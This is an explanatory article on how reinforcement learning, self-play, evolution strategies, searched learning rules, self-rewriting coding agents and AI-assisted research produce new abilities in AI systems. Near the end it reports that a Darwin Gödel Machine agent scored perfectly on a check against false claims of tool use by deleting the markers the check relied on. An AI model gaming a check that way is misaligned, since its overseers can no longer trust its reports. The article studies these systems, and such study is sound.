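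A swap experiment in *KARL* provides better evidence that a skill improved. During long searches, the model has to summarise what it has found so far. When the trained model wrote these summaries for the untrained one, the untrained model's score rose from 44% to 54%. The trained model had learned to write good summaries from a reward for the final answer alone, without being shown any examples.

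Clay and colleagues tested whether rewarding partial success can get past the barrier. For the film quote, they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on how many single-character changes would turn the model's text into the target. The model that started at 0.5% and reached 10% with the old reward reached nearly 50% with the new one.

They also trained a model on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The equation holds when 4*x* = 3*y*, which gives 51 pairs, or when 3*x* = −2*y*, which gives 67. Both lists include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The base model got this right 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised the success rate to 10.2%, and giving credit for each of five steps towards the answer raised it to 92.2%.

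Clay and colleagues see this as proof that RL can teach behaviours the base model hardly ever shows. By the pass@k test, though, neither behaviour was new. A success rate of 3.9% gives a pass@64 of about 92%, and a rate of 0.5% gives a pass@1,000 of about 99%. When they first trained the model to avoid the right answer to the AIME problem, its success rate fell to zero and stayed there even with credit for each step, although the model earned more partial credit over time. They also built the step rewards from the known solution, and tested the model on the problem they had trained it on. The experiments show how much partial credit speeds up learning, but giving that credit requires knowing which steps deserve it.

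### Are the parts present, and can the model sample the whole?

Qu proposes that the two camps have studied models in different states, and that two measurements before RL can distinguish those states. They test whether the model can produce complete solutions within a practical number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when told which step to do. If it can do both, RL makes the solutions more frequent. If it can carry out the steps but never combines them, RL may or may not find the combination. If it can't carry out one of the steps, it needs other training first.

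To test this, Qu used two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so applying them in turn to 41385 gives 13854 and then 43854. Each problem combined two to four operations. Qu trained three small language models on examples of one operation or both, in some cases added 100 or 300 examples of combinations, and then gave every version the same RL.

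The table shows the results for one of the three, Qwen3-1.7B. It gives the share of attempts at combined problems that were right.

| Examples before RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% | 0% |
| One operation, 300 combinations | 0.3% | 17.2% |
| Both operations | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combinations | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Both operations, 300 combinations | 75.1% | 98.8% |

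The version trained on both operations performed each one perfectly but never combined them, so RL had no combination to reward. In 2025 Lifan Yuan and colleagues had found that RL can teach a model to combine two functions it has learned separately. Whether RL succeeds therefore depends on whether the model ever produces the combination by chance.

The measure of complete solutions correctly predicted the outcome for 17 of the 18 versions of the three models. All nine versions that had solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts improved with RL, and eight of the other nine stayed at zero. The exception, a Gemma model, had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once, so there were a few successes to reward.

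The measure of parts did worse. Predicting improvement from whether a version had learned both operations separately would have been right for only 13 of the 18 versions. Three versions that failed the test on the second operation still improved, because they could use it within a combination. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that the measure of parts adds anything to the measure of complete solutions. Learning the parts does seem to make combinations easier to teach. After the same 300 examples of combinations, the Qwen model that had learned both operations was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the model that had learned only one.

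The reconciliation therefore works best as a rule about sampling, that RL needs some successes, or partial successes, to reward. It does not establish how often RL on real problems makes a rare success common and how often it leads to solutions that were out of reach. The operations are also much simpler than the steps of a proof, and it is often unclear what a proof's parts are.

### A few decisions in a long answer

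To find the source of the RL gain, Zhang and colleagues compared the base model's most likely next token with that of its RL-trained version at every position in the text. Where the two differed, at about 4% of tokens, they used the RL model's choice, and otherwise the base model continued as usual. This hybrid solved 18.4% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the RL model, so it recovered about 90% of the gain.

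The RL model almost always began with the word "Alright", and forcing the base model to start the same way recovered 35% of the gain. Such a large effect from one word supports the view that much of the ability was already in the base model. The RL model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of places cut its score to 4.5%. The benefit depended on when the RL model paused. On the AIME problem about pairs of numbers, the base model counted (0, 0) twice in one answer, while the RL model stopped to check for the overlap in one of its answers.

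Changing 4% of tokens can have a large effect. The hybrid's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so it borrowed about 250 token choices per answer, and each one affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. The hybrid's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's.

The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. RL had made the model's answers much more alike, which reduces the benefit of many attempts, and the hybrid kept more of the base model's variety. An RL model may therefore have learned useful decisions even if its pass@k curve is flat at large *k*. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that these decisions lead to solutions the base model could never produce.

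Du and colleagues also found a small, concentrated change in the network's internal activity, mostly in features linked to layout, such as paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 training steps. Reasoning improved later and more slowly, so studies of short RL runs may underestimate what longer ones can do. Most of these experiments also used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Outsiders cannot repeat the pass@k test on the strongest models because companies rarely release the base versions.

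### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how much a network can learn from feedback when it starts with random weights. It received the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games. For any position, its network gave a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who would win.

Before each move, AlphaZero used the network to explore about 800 continuations, and this search usually chose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After each game, gradient descent moved the network's probabilities towards the moves the search chose and its estimates towards the game's result. The improved network then played the next games against itself. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

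Self-play avoids the base model barrier in two ways. The opponent is always about as strong as the player, so both sides win some games and the network can usually learn from the result. The search also supplies moves that the network would rarely have sampled itself, so the network trains on play slightly better than its own.

Each round selects among moves already within reach, but over many rounds the network gains an ability that it did not have at the start in any practical sense. Whether RL "selects" or "creates" abilities depends partly on whether we look at one round or the whole run.

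Language models can also generate some of their own training problems. For *KARL*, a model explored a collection of documents written by people, wrote questions with answers, and then tried each question eight times. Databricks discarded search questions that the model answered correctly every time or never. After the first round of training, the improved model wrote the questions for the next. Chess has exact rules for who has won, but a question written by a model may be ambiguous or come with a wrong answer, so Databricks had another model filter out such questions.

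### Learning without gradients

Evolution strategies use only the score. The method makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and measures how well each copy does. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that helped:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × noise) / *σ*

where *σ* is the size of the noise. The one-weight model from the start shows that this estimates a gradient. At a weight of 0, its loss had a slope of −16. With noise of +0.1 and −0.1, the losses are 3.6 and 6.8. If the score is minus the loss, and we count the noise as +1 and −1 with *σ* = 0.1, the average is (−3.6 + 6.8)/2 = 1.6. Dividing by 0.1 gives 16, the same push that gradient descent would give.

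In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to teach simulated robots to walk and networks to play Atari games. In 2025 *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, by Xin Qiu and colleagues, used the method to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of weights, with only 30 noisy copies per step. The method had seemed unsuited to models this large, because almost none of a random change to billions of weights is in the direction that improves the reward. On Countdown, a puzzle that might involve making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, evolution strategies did better than standard RL methods.

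Thirty copies would be far too few to train a network of that size from random weights. The result suggests that many useful weight settings lie close to those of a pretrained model, and again that much of the ability comes from pretraining. Evolution strategies have practical advantages over policy gradients, since they can use any score for a whole answer and do not need to work out which tokens contributed to it. But if all 30 copies score zero on every problem, the average is zero and the weights do not change.

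## What does searching over the whole training recipe add?

An architecture search, a curriculum or a reward automates one part of the training recipe, and people choose the rest. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed automating all of it. His "AI-generating algorithms" would search for architectures and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which the networks learn. People would write the outer loop and pay for the computing, and the search would produce general abilities, as evolution once did. Clune thought this might be faster than discovering the ingredients of intelligence by hand and working out how to combine them.

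The main obstacle is the compute required, which grows much faster than in a search over architectures alone. With ten options for each of the three parts, there are 1,000 recipes, and testing them all at full size would take as much compute as training 1,000 finished models. Existing systems therefore automate one part at a time, use small networks, or leave the network unchanged and search over the software around it.

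### Learning rules found by search

A learning rule turns experience into changes to the weights. In reinforcement learning, people have usually designed this rule by hand. One of the best known, temporal-difference learning, corrects an early forecast using a later one. Suppose an agent expects to collect 5 more points, then earns 1 point and expects 6 more. The point earned plus the new forecast makes 7, so the rule moves the first forecast from 5 towards 7.

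Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched over formulas for the loss. Starting from scratch on simple control tasks and grid worlds, their search rediscovered temporal-difference learning. Starting from DQN, an established method, it found two new formulas that also worked well on tasks outside the search, including Atari games.

The rule can also be a neural network. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), many agents train in different environments, all using the same rule to update their weights. The outer loop then adjusts the rule. Because the rule does not depend on the agents' architecture, it can train other architectures too.

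Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach much further in a paper published in *Nature* in 2025. Each agent plays a game and outputs action probabilities, along with extra numbers that have no fixed meaning. The rule, a second network, takes these outputs and the rewards and returns a target for each output. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards the targets. After several such updates, the outer loop measures how much reward the agent now earns and backpropagates through the updates to adjust the rule's weights. Both loops therefore use gradient descent, and the search determines what the extra numbers should predict, a choice designers normally make.

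A search on 57 Atari games produced the first rule, which beat the best hand-written rules on those games. It also beat hand-written methods on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels that was not used in the search. A second rule, Disco103, came from a search on 103 environments. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), it matched or beat human-designed rules on Atari, Procgen and Crafter, a survival game. Only the Crafter result tests the rule outside its search, because the 103 environments included Atari and Procgen.

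Good results on new games are evidence that an outer loop can find a broadly useful way of learning, but these games all have one learner and a built-in score. In a cooperative game, each update to one player changes the situations and rewards its teammate encounters, and the teammate's learning then changes the first player's data. The 2026 paper retests Disco103 in cooperative games, which differ from anything in the original search.

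### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more radical kind of search, the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change would improve it. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests changes instead of proving that they help.

The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model with frozen weights and a harness. In each round it picks some agents from an archive and has them edit their own code. A new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit software. The system also scores each new agent on programming tasks, and agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked in later rounds.

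The best agent solved 50% of its tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, so these gains came from changes to the harness, such as better tools for viewing and editing files.

Two controls each removed one part of the method. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in coding skill could not help with later changes. The second had no archive, so every new agent had to build on the latest one. Both did clearly worse than the full system. The archive helps because some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them, much as Safdar and Saadeldin's rule did in their search for image networks.

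An agent's own score may also poorly predict its descendants' scores. Suppose one agent scores 40% and its descendants never pass 42%, while another scores 30% and its descendants reach 50%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, evaluates an agent by its whole line of descent, so it would rank the second agent higher.

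In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two less constrained systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. None of these systems changes the language model's weights, so they search over a much smaller part of the training recipe than Clune had in mind.

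### A search with no target

Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, shows what an archive can produce when nobody sets a goal. The site showed 15 pictures, a visitor chose one or more as parents, and the program produced 15 more with small random changes. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could breed new ones from it. Visitors found pictures of skulls, butterflies and cars this way, usually without having set out to make them.

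Each picture came from its own small neural network, which takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. The networks started very simple, and breeding changed their weights and sometimes added units or connections. Because the inputs are just positions, one picture shows everything the network does, and the response of each unit inside it can also be shown as a picture. This would be impossible for a language model because its range of inputs is endless.

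In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared the network behind a Picbreeder skull with one trained by gradient descent. They first converted the bred network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull, using all 65,536 pixels at each step. The resulting skull looks identical to the original. Without the conversion, gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts.

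The researchers drew the response of every unit in both networks. The bred network contains only 24 distinct patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers and persists, and separate units handle the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contains many more patterns, most of them irregular, and none of its 12 inner layers shows the skull's symmetry.

A single unit can make a whole picture symmetric. One type of unit in these networks computes 2*e*^(−*x*²) − 1, where *x* is the horizontal position. Its output is about 0.56 at both *x* = −0.5 and *x* = 0.5, so anything that depends on horizontal position only through this unit is the same on both sides. A network can also draw the two sides with separate units. The picture may be just as good, but changing the units for the left eye then leaves the right eye unchanged.

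In the second comparison, the researchers tested this directly by moving one weight at a time through a range of values and redrawing the picture. In the bred network, one weight made the skull open and close its mouth, and another made it wink. In a bred apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, almost every such change produced a meaningless distortion. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to show in the paper but released the full set.

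They call the bred network's internal organisation "unified" and "factored" because it represents each feature once and keeps different features separate. They call the trained network's "fractured" and "entangled". To check whether the trained network only looked disordered because it stored the same features as combinations of units, they examined combinations and changed many weights at once. They found the same disorder, and found it again in networks trained with a more standard type of unit.

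### Why might the path matter?

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th generations, before any face did, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the skull, and nothing in its loss rewarded finding symmetry first. Evolution alone does not seem to explain the difference. In a 2011 experiment, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley gave the same evolutionary algorithm a Picbreeder picture as its target, and it produced larger and messier networks than the original breeding had.

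A network's internal organisation could affect what it learns next. To learn a skull with an open mouth, the bred network needs to change only one weight, while the trained one may need changes throughout. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that networks organised like Picbreeder's are less prone to forget what they have learned as they continue learning.

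However, the test with single weights favours the bred networks. Picbreeder's visitors chose among pictures made by random changes to the weights, so they kept returning to networks in which such changes gave interesting results. Training by gradient descent did not select for that property. The comparison shows that a perfect score does not guarantee a well-organised network, but it does not show that gradient descent cannot find one.

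The experiment also covers only three pictures. A single skull contains no evidence that mouths open or that other skulls are symmetric, whereas a language model sees many examples of most regularities. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once, but they doubt that this would help at the frontiers of knowledge, where examples are scarce.

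*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions to such pictures only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. The architecture may therefore explain part of what looks like a fault of gradient descent.

### Do larger models have the same fault?

The evidence from language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, a 2020 model, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese in all three trials. This suggests it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 got both right, but as the two skulls illustrate, we can't tell from correct answers whether it learned one general procedure or more special ones.

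*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests the opposite. It trained transformers on sequences whose hidden causes consist of independent parts, and concluded that the models learn to represent the parts separately. In one case, this takes only 10 dimensions, while representing every combination of the parts would take 242. Five parts with three states each would give these figures, since 3⁵ − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10. The data came from simple artificial processes, so the paper doesn't show whether the same happens with web text.

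Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get well-organised networks from gradient descent by changing the loss. They train a second, small network to compress the main network's internal activity and then rebuild it. The main network's loss becomes

loss on the task + strength × error in rebuilding the activity

The second term pushes the main network towards regular patterns because they are easier to compress. The second network learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best. If it learned from all the activity, it would also adapt to the irregular patterns, and the pressure to remove them would fade.

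On the Picbreeder butterfly, this gave more symmetric internal patterns, though the result depended on the random starting weights. The researchers then trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a standard test of grokking, or delayed generalisation. Numbers wrap around at 97, so 3 ÷ 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which wraps around to 3. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, it reached 99% accuracy on the unseen half after a median of 98,000 steps. The best version of the new method needed 8,000.

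The comparison leaves out the compute used to run the second network. The researchers also tuned their method by trial and error, but kept the ordinary penalty at one value that worked reliably. In two of the four versions, a second network with fixed random weights still cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.4 to 3, so some of the gain comes from pressure to compress. The method has yet to work on a large language model. But it suggests that gradient descent can find a more regular network without an open-ended search if the loss includes a term that favours regularity.

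### How far have laboratories automated the outer loop?

The largest automated outer loops now run inside AI companies, where language models help develop their successors. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, based on ratings by the company's own models. According to OpenAI's figures for October, its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

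METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out whether such help speeds up progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

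Those estimates depend heavily on the method. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The index covers tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate gains on other tasks. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the work because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

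In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, the company's work would not necessarily go 12 times as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would take about 54% as long, a speed-up of about 1.85 times.

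People still direct this loop. METR found that most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised one of METR's conclusions as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But the trend is fast enough that METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

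### Who chooses the score?

A search needs some way to rank its results, however much of the recipe it covers. Oh and colleagues used game scores, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used programming tasks with automatic tests. One side experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have run tools. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the check relied on.

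Someone still has to choose a score when another outer loop is added. A system that can rewrite its own method for choosing parents needs a benchmark to tell whether the new method is better. Natural selection ranked organisms by survival, so nobody had to choose a score, but it produced far more bacteria than organisms with minds. An engineer who wants general abilities has to specify a score that favours them, and people disagree about how to measure such abilities.

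Picbreeder had no fixed target, but its visitors' taste guided the search. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues tested whether AI can supply that taste. They rebuilt Picbreeder and had models that understand images choose the parents, publish pictures and rate each other's work. On one measure of variety, the models' archive scored 0.614 and an archive made by random choices scored 0.612. The models did better than chance at finding recognisable objects. Giving them 1,000 different personalities raised their variety score to 0.665, but also added more noisy, nondescript pictures to the archive.

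Earle and colleagues judged the human archive to be more varied and evocative than any of the models' archives. They traced the ancestry of a car in each archive. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car, while the models' line passed through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. People were more willing to abandon what a picture had been and follow what it had started to resemble. Stronger models may learn to do this, but an outer loop that relied on these models' judgement would explore less than people did.
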